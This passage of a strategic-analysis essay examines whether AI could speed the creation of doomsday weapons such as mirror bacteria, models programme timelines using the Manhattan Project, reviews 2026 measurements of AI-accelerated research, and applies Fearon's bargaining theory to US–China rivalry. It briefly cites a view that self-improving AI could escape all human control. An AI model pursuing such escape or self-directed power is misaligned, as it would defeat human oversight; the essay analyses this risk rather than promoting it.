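Zhu also says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". One expert consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, called the step from mirror molecules to a working bacterium an enormous leap. He added that nobody knows whether such a bacterium would be stable or competitive outside a laboratory.

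These are good reasons to doubt that mirror bacteria will arrive soon, but weak evidence that they would be harmless. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts both that they will arrive soon and that they would be very dangerous, and puts the threat at about "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity. Other critics point out that some sugar molecules already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and that the immune system recognises both. If so, it may detect more of a mirror bacterium than the warning assumes.

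Fady thinks researchers could test this fairly easily by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything alive. His organisation's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously challenged the central claim, and that the open questions are mostly about which bacterium would be worst. The critics may well be right that the worst case is unlikely, but hardly anyone on either side wants to make the organism to find out.

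### Would a state want one?

Mirror bacteria look even less useful for winning a war than the diseases that Nixon gave up as weapons. Nobody could aim them or call them back, and they could destroy the attacker's harvest along with the enemy's. Generals could not test them in the open, because a successful test might itself cause the catastrophe.

The RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still gives reasons someone might try to create it. A government might reject the scientists' concerns, believe it could control the risks, or assume that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. If the scientists' warning is right, the government would be mistaken in each case.

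A country would be wrong to think it could protect its own side from mirror bacteria, though the idea would be tempting. The Soviet Union had vaccinated almost everyone against smallpox, and a government with advanced AI might hope to do the same with new vaccines and drugs. But to keep its people fed, it would also need to protect crops, livestock and the wild species they depend on. One proposed remedy is to release viruses made to attack the bacteria, but according to the technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, this has "little realistic prospect" of averting the damage.

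A desperate government might instead want mirror bacteria as a threat. They would have some of the qualities Kahn listed for a deterrent. They would be frightening, and most countries could afford them at half a billion dollars, which is about one two-hundredth of Kahn's lowest price for a doomsday machine, adjusted for inflation.

They would do badly on the others. An enemy might side with Ellington and decide the weapon was a dud, and its owner could not prove otherwise without using it. A live culture can also escape, whereas a cobalt bomb in a bunker does nothing until someone sets it off. A state that announced such a weapon would give every other country, including its allies, a reason to destroy the laboratory.

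The argument that won in 1950, that the rival will build it anyway, is much weaker here. American hydrogen bombs could at least deter the Soviet Union from using its own. A second stock of mirror bacteria would mostly add a second place from which they could leak. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each laboratory has an independent 2 per cent chance of a disastrous leak every year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one leak is

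1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent with one laboratory, and 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55 per cent with two.

A country that built mirror bacteria to match a rival would therefore make its own people less safe, unless the threat of retaliating with them deterred a deliberate release that nuclear weapons could not deter. For this reason, Kalra and colleagues want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so.

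### What AI might do to the date

The estimate of ten to 30 years is based on current trajectories, according to Ireland, so much faster research would shorten it. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) identifies AI and automation as technologies that could help researchers build synthetic cells. Progress on synthetic cells also brings mirror cells closer. The UN board expects progress to make mirror cells less costly and less complex to build, which would allow more people to try.

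None of these sources gives a date adjusted for AI, but a rough calculation is possible. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If that tenfold speed-up applied to every part of the work, ten to 30 years would shrink to one to three. Some laboratory work may not speed up at all, however. If T is the time needed without AI, and s is the share of it that AI cannot shorten, the new time is

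sT + (1 − s)T/10.

With T at 20 years, the work takes 11 years if AI cannot shorten half of it, and just under four if AI cannot shorten a tenth. The date therefore depends more on the slow laboratory steps than on how capable the AI is. Both periods begin only once such AI exists and somebody decides to use it for this purpose.

AI could also make it possible to build the organism before anyone can predict what it would do. A note on an earlier National Academies report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), described AI models then as limited in predicting how germs cause disease. Models have improved quickly since. But a government would need very reliable predictions before it could sensibly trust a plan to protect its own population, and it would have no outbreak to check them against.

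### What a public warning can and cannot do

The warning changed plans for openly published research partly because it came early, before anyone had a factory or a large budget to defend. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, survived for decades because powerful people depended on it. The field of mirror-bacteria research was also small, and some of the people best able to build the bacteria wrote the warning. Oppenheimer's committee could not prevent the hydrogen bomb by refusing to work on it, because Teller and others were eager to do so. Researchers also lost little by giving up mirror bacteria, since chemists can make the useful molecules by other means.

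Pledges and funding rules would not stop a government from building mirror bacteria in a secret military laboratory, and Kalra and colleagues find few reliable early signs that would reveal such work. A ban on mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention is under discussion, but the Soviet Union broke that treaty for two decades. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could help limit an outbreak, but only after somebody had made the organism. For the same reason, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, see the present as a rare chance to stop a global threat before it emerges.

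Publicity could also give a government the idea of building mirror bacteria. Lilienthal made a similar complaint when Szilard spoke on the radio. The case for speaking out is stronger this time, because ordinary research was already heading towards mirror life. According to the technical report, as described in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, well-intentioned science would probably have created it eventually if nobody had objected. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it.

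A public warning may have some effect even inside a secret programme. Secrecy kept most potential critics of the Soviet programme from learning about it, but biologists in China, Russia and the United States can now read the case against mirror bacteria years before any ministry recruits them, and some would repeat it to their superiors. Scientists working in China helped write the case, which makes it harder for officials there to dismiss it as an American trick.

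Biologists have this influence only as long as governments need them. They can stop a project by refusing to work on it, or slow it down by arguing against it from within. If AI systems could do most of the research, a government could go ahead with a handful of people who had never believed the warning.

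## The Manhattan Project and how automated research would change the timetable

A government that handed its weapons research to AI would still have to build the weapon, and the Manhattan Project shows that building is a large part of such a programme. In that project, the United States turned a laboratory discovery into a usable atomic bomb during a great-power war, and a new wartime crash programme would have to do roughly the same.

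### From fission to the first test

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, according to the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. The following August, Albert Einstein, with Leo Szilard's help, warned President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to powerful bombs. The Nuclear Museum dates the official start of the Manhattan Project to 13 August 1942, though the National Park Service gives 18 June. That December, physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped two more on Japan in August.

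The test came 79 months after the discovery. If the project officially began in August, 44 of those months came before it began and 35 after. For much of the first 44 months, officials were deciding whether to take a strange idea seriously, and faster research would not necessarily have made them decide sooner.

The Americans started work on the bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. A crash programme can finish a few weeks too late for the war that prompted it, so a modest speed-up can sometimes decide whether a weapon is ready in time.

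### Four per cent for Los Alamos

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion the project had cost by the end of 1945. "Plant" in the last column probably means construction and large one-off purchases rather than daily running costs.

| Part of the project | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share of total | Plant as a share of this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
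| Oak Ridge (uranium) | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water (a back-up) | 27 | 1% | 59% |

About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that made the bomb's nuclear material. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, received 4 per cent, and all research, including Los Alamos, received less than 8 per cent. The project employed more than 130,000 people. Wellerstein quotes Oppenheimer telling Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but that they could never have made it without industry.

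Wellerstein thinks that German scientists, despite some mistakes, were not very far behind in their understanding of the atomic bomb, but that Germany never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial programme. An AI system that gave a government perfect knowledge of how to build the bomb would have left it in roughly the same position, with the factories still to build.

Money is only a rough guide to time, however. A design team on 4 per cent of the budget can delay the whole project, because the factories are useless without a design. The Americans also spent heavily to save time. They built several kinds of uranium plant at once, as well as the plutonium works, because nobody knew which method would succeed, and they began construction long before the design was ready. Better predictions would have made some of these plants unnecessary, so even AI that only thinks could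 reduce construction somewhat by showing which plants to leave out.

Once the factories existed, further bombs were much easier to make. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of the first four bombs at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but that figure includes the cost of the whole industrial system, whose plants went on producing material after the war. The whole project also took less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war, so cost would not have stopped it from going faster.

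Germany and Japan could not seriously attack the Manhattan Project's factories in Tennessee and Washington state, but a nuclear-armed rival today could destroy such factories within hours. A country rushing to develop a new weapon during a war would therefore favour one it could make in small, hidden buildings, which is another reason to worry about biological weapons.

### A model of the timetable

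Suppose that a weapons programme needs R years of thinking and B years of building and testing. If AI makes thinking a times faster, and building and testing b times faster, the programme takes

T = R/a + B/b.

Suppose a ten-year programme consists of four years of thinking and six of building. If thinking becomes ten times faster and building doesn't change, the programme takes 4/10 + 6 = 6.4 years. If building also becomes three times faster, it takes 4/10 + 6/3 = 2.4 years. Making the AI cleverer without improving the factories soon stops helping, because even instant thinking would leave six years of building.

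The estimate for mirror bacteria used the same arithmetic but assumed no speed-up for the slow part. Automated factories and laboratories would speed that part up, which is why Martin's scenario needs time to automate production as well as research.

The Manhattan Project fits the model only loosely, but it is still a useful example. If all 44 months before August 1942 count as thinking, which overstates how much AI would have helped, and the remaining 35 count as building, then thinking ten times faster would have cut the total from 79 months to about 39. Building three times faster as well would have cut it to about 16. The hydrogen bomb took 33 months, 13 to find the idea and 20 more to explode a device. Speeding up only the thinking tenfold would have cut that to about 21.

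The model adds thinking time to building time, which may overstate the total because the two can overlap, as they did in the Manhattan Project. It also leaves out failed tests, which send the designers back to work and start another round with its own wait for a test. AI might reduce the number of rounds, in which case better thinking would shorten B as well as R. The sharpest disagreement about AI and technology is over how far better thinking can replace building and testing.

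### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a detailed argument that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. It starts from the fact that the world's total research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI models of a given ability, by contrast, become about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. The number of models that companies can run at once therefore grows by about

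10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.

If AI systems match the combined output of human researchers, total research effort will start growing roughly as fast as AI's contribution to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is fairly likely within a decade or two.

More effort does not produce progress in proportion, since researchers make the easy discoveries first and duplicate one another's work when many of them tackle a problem at once. Allowing for this, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their cautious projection, AI effort grows five times a year after matching humans, which makes about ten million-fold in a decade. (Another passage puts the cautious figure at ten billion, but the smaller one already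 exceeds the requirement a thousand times over.)

The allowance for experiments is the weak point, because raising the requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for slow physical work. In the model above it can't, because B/b stays the same however large a becomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour choosing the most informative experiments, reuse old data, and replace many experiments with simulations. This is convincing for fields such as synthetic biology if the simulations are accurate, but simulations could not have produced the material that Oak Ridge made.

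They also point out that average progress can be very fast even if some fields barely move. A century of progress in mathematics and computing could make up for little progress in medicine. That is a fair answer about civilisation as a whole, but a weapons programme has to wait for its slowest essential part. If design takes a month and building the factory takes five years, the weapon takes at least five years.

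Leopold Aschenbrenner made an even bolder forecast in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his view that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. AI has since taken on a large share of AI research, but that is intellectual work, and there is little sign of factories on the scale he described.

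### When factories build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect production to speed up eventually. Industry can now grow only as fast as there are people to run and repair the machines. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, they could build more robots, mines and power stations, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to speed up gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person".

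This kind of growth could lead to a worse-than-nuclear war without any new weapon, because a country with a much larger industrial base could make many more nuclear warheads. An arsenal that doubled every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a war with today's arsenals would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but they think one would be much more likely with arsenals many times larger.

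In the model, R is almost zero for this route because the nuclear powers already know how to make warheads, so the timetable depends on b. The route also avoids most of the "irrational" decision in Martin's scenario, since a government would only have to keep ordering more of a weapon it already owns, rather than approve a doomsday weapon. American officials rejected Teller's giant bombs but willingly accumulated the same explosive power in smaller ones.

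But the superpowers also stopped expanding their nuclear arsenals. The world's stockpiles peaked in the 1980s and then shrank to a fraction of that size, although both sides could have afforded to maintain them. More warheads add little once a country can destroy every target it cares about. A country would need a reason to expand on a large scale. For example, if a rival built a missile shield that stopped most incoming missiles, the country might build many more so that it could fire more.

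### Organisations and open-ended problems

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but society to change more slowly. They argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulations. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, finds that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

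Weapons programmes are dangerous too, but a government can remove many of these limits by decree. The Manhattan Project didn't need planning permission or a safety regulator's approval, and Soviet biologists worked in violation of a treaty for two decades. If regulation were the main thing slowing AI, it would slow a secret military programme less than it would slow almost anything else. But secrecy also causes delays, because people who aren't allowed to talk to each other can't easily correct each other's mistakes.

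Another part of the argument applies more directly to weapons. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. This result is for the agents of 2026 and may not hold for better models, on which they plan to repeat the test.

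Weapons research falls between the two kinds of task. A test shows clearly whether a bomb explodes, but it may take years to prepare, and nobody can run it a million times to train an AI system. Other questions have no safe test, such as whether a doomsday disease would spare the people of the country that made it. The lack of a safe test would be a serious obstacle for a cautious government but might not be for a reckless one.

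Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as changeable, and want researchers to ask whether better computer simulation or different institutions could speed up drug testing. A weapons ministry would ask the same about its own tests and factories, and it would probably have more money and fewer critics than a drug company.

### How much faster AI research became in 2026

The best measurements of AI's effect on research come from companies that make AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

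To derive the figure, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. The grades are not independent, because Claude was assessing its own work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will check such figures.

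METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has examined whether AI assistance makes Anthropic faster. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

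These results are roughly consistent with the 26 per cent figure. If AI had made 26 per cent of the work instantaneous and left the rest alone, research would have become only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times faster. A doubling requires AI to have sped up much of the work that people still lead as well. (The calculation treats a share of tasks as a share of time, so it is only a rough check.)

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for a forecast. It also quotes an extrapolation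 in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and nearly all of that research is automated by the end of the year. A curve that rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months makes this believable, though the last few per cent may be much harder than the first.

Google DeepMind, the other major laboratory to report on the question, found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November.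 An executive's remark about new products is weaker evidence than a measurement, but AI's contribution could also have changed in the weeks between the two reports.

AI's effect on programmers' speed is getting harder to measure. A trial with early-2025 models found that they slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models sped programmers up, but some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the speedup.

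A large speed-up in one part of a job may hardly change the final output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). In the model, making coding 2.8 times faster would raise output by 30 per cent if coding had taken about 36 per cent of the time and nothing else changed. The rest of the time would be spent deciding what to make, checking it and getting it to users.

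If finishing a phone app involves so much work that AI doesn't speed up, building a new weapon will involve more. The Manhattan Project would be among the projects with the most such work. An engineered disease would need far less construction, but the Soviet programme's stockpiles still held only unmodified strains after nearly two decades of genetic research.

### Breaking a code in 60 hours

AI should have its greatest effect on work that can be done entirely on a computer. One example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model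 needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

In this case B is close to zero, because mathematicians could check the attack on paper and by computer, without a factory or a test site. Dividing two years by 60 hours doesn't give the speed-up, because the experts had other work and might never have found the attack.

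Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery protected people who might have relied on it later. If an intelligence agency had found a flaw like this in an encryption scheme already in use, it might have kept it secret and read its rival's messages. The same research can serve attack or defence, and outsiders may not learn which it served until much later.

Martin doubts that cyberattacks could be worse than nuclear war unless the world is very heavily automated. The work that AI speeds up most is therefore only loosely related to the weapons in his scenario. It bears more directly on the systems that make deterrence work, including the networks that carry launch orders and the software that searches sonar recordings for submarines.

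### Weapons laboratories and factories

Weapons laboratories have begun to use the same AI systems. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories already rely on simulation to maintain the stockpile, so AI fits easily into their work. Its effect on weapons research is much harder to establish than its effect on AI research, because no weapons laboratory has published figures comparable to Anthropic's.

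American warhead production shows how little design knowledge can help when the factories are missing. The United States made more than a thousand plutonium cores a year during the Cold War, until its main plant stopped work in 1989. Congress later required the capacity to make 80 a year by 2030, and officials have long warned that they will miss the date. The weapons laboratories understand cores and have some of the world's fastest computers, but they are short of suitable buildings, equipment and trained workers. A wartime government would move faster, but it would face the same kind of shortage.

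Some factories are already highly automated. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years run plants in which robots build other robots, reportedly for weeks at a time with nobody on the factory floor. But people still build the plants, supply the parts and fix what breaks. These factories produce cheaply but can't reproduce themselves, and the rapid growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe depends on self-reproducing machines.

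For a weapon that needs new industry, we can reasonably assume that *a* is well above 1 and rising, while *b* is still close to 1. Of the two parts of Martin's condition, having enough time to automate production is the harder to meet.

### Windows of two, five and ten years

The table assumes that a government starts the illustrative ten-year programme on the first day of the research window. It shows how many years of the window would remain after the weapon was finished.

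| Speed-up | Time needed | Two-year window | Five-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | Too late | Too late | 0 |
| Thinking ×10 | 6.4 years | Too late | Too late | 3.6 |
| Thinking ×10, building ×3 | 2.4 years | Too late | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Thinking and building ×10 | 1 year | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The weapon is ready within a two-year window only if factories speed up about as much as research. If the window is ten years, faster research alone is enough, and factory speed mainly determines how early the weapon is ready.

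That remaining time matters because war has to break out while the weapon exists. If the chance of a great-power war were 1 per cent a year, an invented figure, the chance would be about 7 per cent over 7.6 years and under 3 per cent over 2.6 years. A government that waited 18 months before starting in the five-year window would have the weapon for only about a year, and might still have made only a few.

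A long window also helps people who want to prevent the war. Governments can use the extra years to negotiate, build defences and learn from near misses. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took almost five years from the start of formal talks in 1958 to agree on the partial test ban of 1963. If talks that slow began at the same time as a 2.4-year weapons project, they would end long after the weapon was finished.

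MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that faster technology does not make people think or negotiate faster. They imagine all the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening within the decade after 1925, which would shorten the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. AI advisers might help leaders keep up, but deciding whether to trust them would also take time.

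### When AI improves too fast for the scenario

Beyond a certain point, faster progress in AI may make the war less likely, because it could shorten the window more than it shortens the programme. If thinking goes from 10 to 100 times its normal speed while building stays at three times, the illustrative programme falls only from 2.4 years to just over 2. If the same advance cuts the window from five years to one, the weapon arrives about a year too late.

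The window could close that quickly under either of two views described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Those who expect dominance think that once AI can do AI research, any lead will reinforce itself until the leading country can easily disable its rivals' forces and shut down their AI programmes. Those who expect extinction agree about the speed but think nobody will be able to control the resulting AI. In either case, the rivals would not have years to build matching doomsday weapons.

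*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also describes a more sceptical school, which expects AI to replace much human labour without letting one country prevail over all the others. The contest would then last longer, but AI would be less likely to produce radically new weapons. The scenario fits best between these views, in a world where AI transforms research and industry and then levels off for some years before it settles the rivalry.

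Such a pause is quite possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that progress would accelerate once AI systems do AI research. Otherwise, each generation of these systems would find fewer improvements than the last, and robots and factories would have time to catch up. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow progress, as could an agreement between the companies or governments involved.

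Software that threatens command networks or finds submarines needs no new heavy industry, so it could arrive years before factories that can build a substitute for the missiles it endangers. During those years, a government might have good reason to doubt its nuclear deterrent but would still have to rely on it. A war that began then could end long before anyone had finished a weapon worse than nuclear ones.

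## The US–China contest over advanced AI as a cause of war

A government that doubts its nuclear deterrent can still choose whether to fight, and both sides would usually do better to settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why sensible governments sometimes fail to settle. His account helps show when the US–China contest over advanced AI could end in war.

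### Why a deal can fail

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to whoever gets all of it. The first state would win a war with probability p. Fighting would inflict losses of a on the first state and b on its rival, measured on the same scale. War is then worth p − a to the first state and 1 − p − b to its rival, so both prefer any deal that gives the first state a share between p − a and p + b. If the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side's losses would be 0.1, any share between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting.

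Fearon gave three reasons why rivals might still fail to reach such a deal: private information, indivisible issues and commitment problems. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how each would change once AI automates research.

States know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to mislead. If each of two rivals believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and expects losses from fighting worth 10 per cent of what is in dispute, each will insist on at least 60 per cent, and no deal can give both that much. Talking may not help, because a weak state will bluff and a strong one may not want to reveal a secret weapon that its enemy could then learn to counter. If each expected losses worth 50 per cent, however, the same overconfident rivals would each settle for 20 per cent.

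AI makes such misjudgements more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, points out that planes and missiles are easy to count but AI isn't, and that tests of what AI can do are often wrong. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that enemy hackers had already compromised its forces. People have misread new technology on this scale before. As AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) recalls, many people before the First World War believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief encouraged governments to march quickly, but the inventions turned out to favour the defender.

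Cotton-Barratt agrees with Fearon that indivisible issues, which rivals can't split, rarely cause war by themselves, because governments can usually offer something else in exchange. For example, governments that find it hard to share sovereignty over Taiwan could still share access to its chips. AI might create new indivisible disputes if one country wanted nobody to build very powerful AI and another was determined to build it.

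### Fighting before the balance shifts

Commitment problems are the most worrying of the three in a race for AI. A rising state may sincerely promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is much stronger. Suppose that the declining state's chance of winning a war will soon fall by d. If it fights now, it can expect p − a. If it waits, the most that its stronger rival will concede later to avoid a war is (p − d) + b. Fighting now is better if

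p − a > (p − d) + b, or d > a + b.

So a declining state is tempted to fight when its chance of winning will fall by more than both sides' combined losses from war. For example, a state's chance might be about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If each side would lose 0.1 from war, fighting now is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth at most 0.4, so the state has a reason to attack. If each side would lose 0.5, which is closer to a nuclear war, fighting now is worth 0.1 and waiting could be worth as much as 0.8. Losses of 0.5 each rule out preventive war in this model, because no state's chance of winning can fall by more than 1.

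The model leaves out concessions the rising state could make now to avoid war, so it somewhat overstates the likelihood of war. It also measures the harm of war relative to what is at stake. A million deaths might count as 0.5 in a dispute over an island, but as far less to a government that expects to lose its independence. Rendall and his co-authors note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

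History fits the condition fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two occasions when people seriously discussed preventive attacks on a rising nuclear power. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age, and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the target had few nuclear weapons or none, so the United States would have lost relatively little by attacking, but it attacked neither country.

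AI could change the calculation by reducing b, the rising state's losses from a war fought after the shift. If AI lets that state destroy its enemy's nuclear forces without fear of retaliation, b falls to almost nothing. A declining state that expects its chance of winning to drop from 0.6 to 0.05 would then get 0.1 from fighting now, even with losses of 0.5, and at most 0.05 from waiting. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war only if the declining state expects its own to keep deterring its rival.

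The weaker side would have to be very sure that they were about to stop. Suppose that if the AI project fails, the state keeps a settlement worth 0.6. Waiting is then worse than fighting only if the chance that the project succeeds, q, satisfies

0.05q + 0.6(1 − q) < 0.1,

which means that q must be above 91 per cent. These figures are invented, but a gamble this desperate needs something close to certainty, and governments seldom have that about a technology nobody has built.

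A preventive war would also tend to come before the doomsday weapons of the 60-Second War existed. Once both sides had them, war would be so destructive that hardly any shift in power could justify an attack. A war at that stage would more likely start because one side misjudged the other.

### What Washington and Beijing believe

It is hard to tell from public statements whether either government expects a decisive shift. In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States led China. Two years earlier, a commission that advises Congress had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Rendall and his co-authors observe that the American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. A government that believed a lead of a few months would be decisive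 would probably not let its rival buy those chips.

China's intentions are even harder to judge. Its latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve global leadership in AI, according to AI Frontiers. But Rendall and his co-authors find that China isn't obviously behaving, at least in public, as though it were racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States are almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story of such a race. These accounts are compatible, because a country can want to lead in factory robots and medical software without believing that superintelligence is near.

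The think tank IAPS adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. IAPS also expects China to follow American progress closely, since American AI projects probably can't keep Chinese spies out. Chinese scepticism makes a preventive attack less likely for now, but it could end suddenly if spies reported that an American system had begun to improve itself faster than anyone could follow. Rendall and his co-authors think clear evidence of such self-improvement would tempt a rival to attack more than anything else would.

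Without that evidence, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A data centre training an AI system looks much like one running film recommendations, whereas the missiles the Soviet Union put in Cuba were a far more obvious threat.

In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow point, that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered giving up that authority. The agreement does not limit the race for more capable AI, which is what could create a commitment problem. In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors were still urging the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. They think joint research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI run into the difficulties that defeated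 early plans for international control of atomic energy.

Cotton-Barratt suggests an agreement on how to share both the power and the money that AI brings. The two sides would have to reach it before either was strong enough to ignore it. AI systems that both sides trusted might eventually enforce such agreements, but Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to arise before both sides trust any such system.

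### Could AI defeat a second strike?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country overpower its rivals in most ways but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. For example, the country might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power and water supplies. A "strategic monopoly" would end nuclear deterrence as well. AI might achieve that by finding hidden missiles, intercepting them, or deceiving the enemy so elaborately that it didn't know it was under attack.

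Fearon doubts that AI will ever give a country a strategic monopoly. In a chapter for the Perry World House volume published with RAND in 2025, he argues that to gain one, a country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards, and that both are extremely hard against a rival that has prepared.

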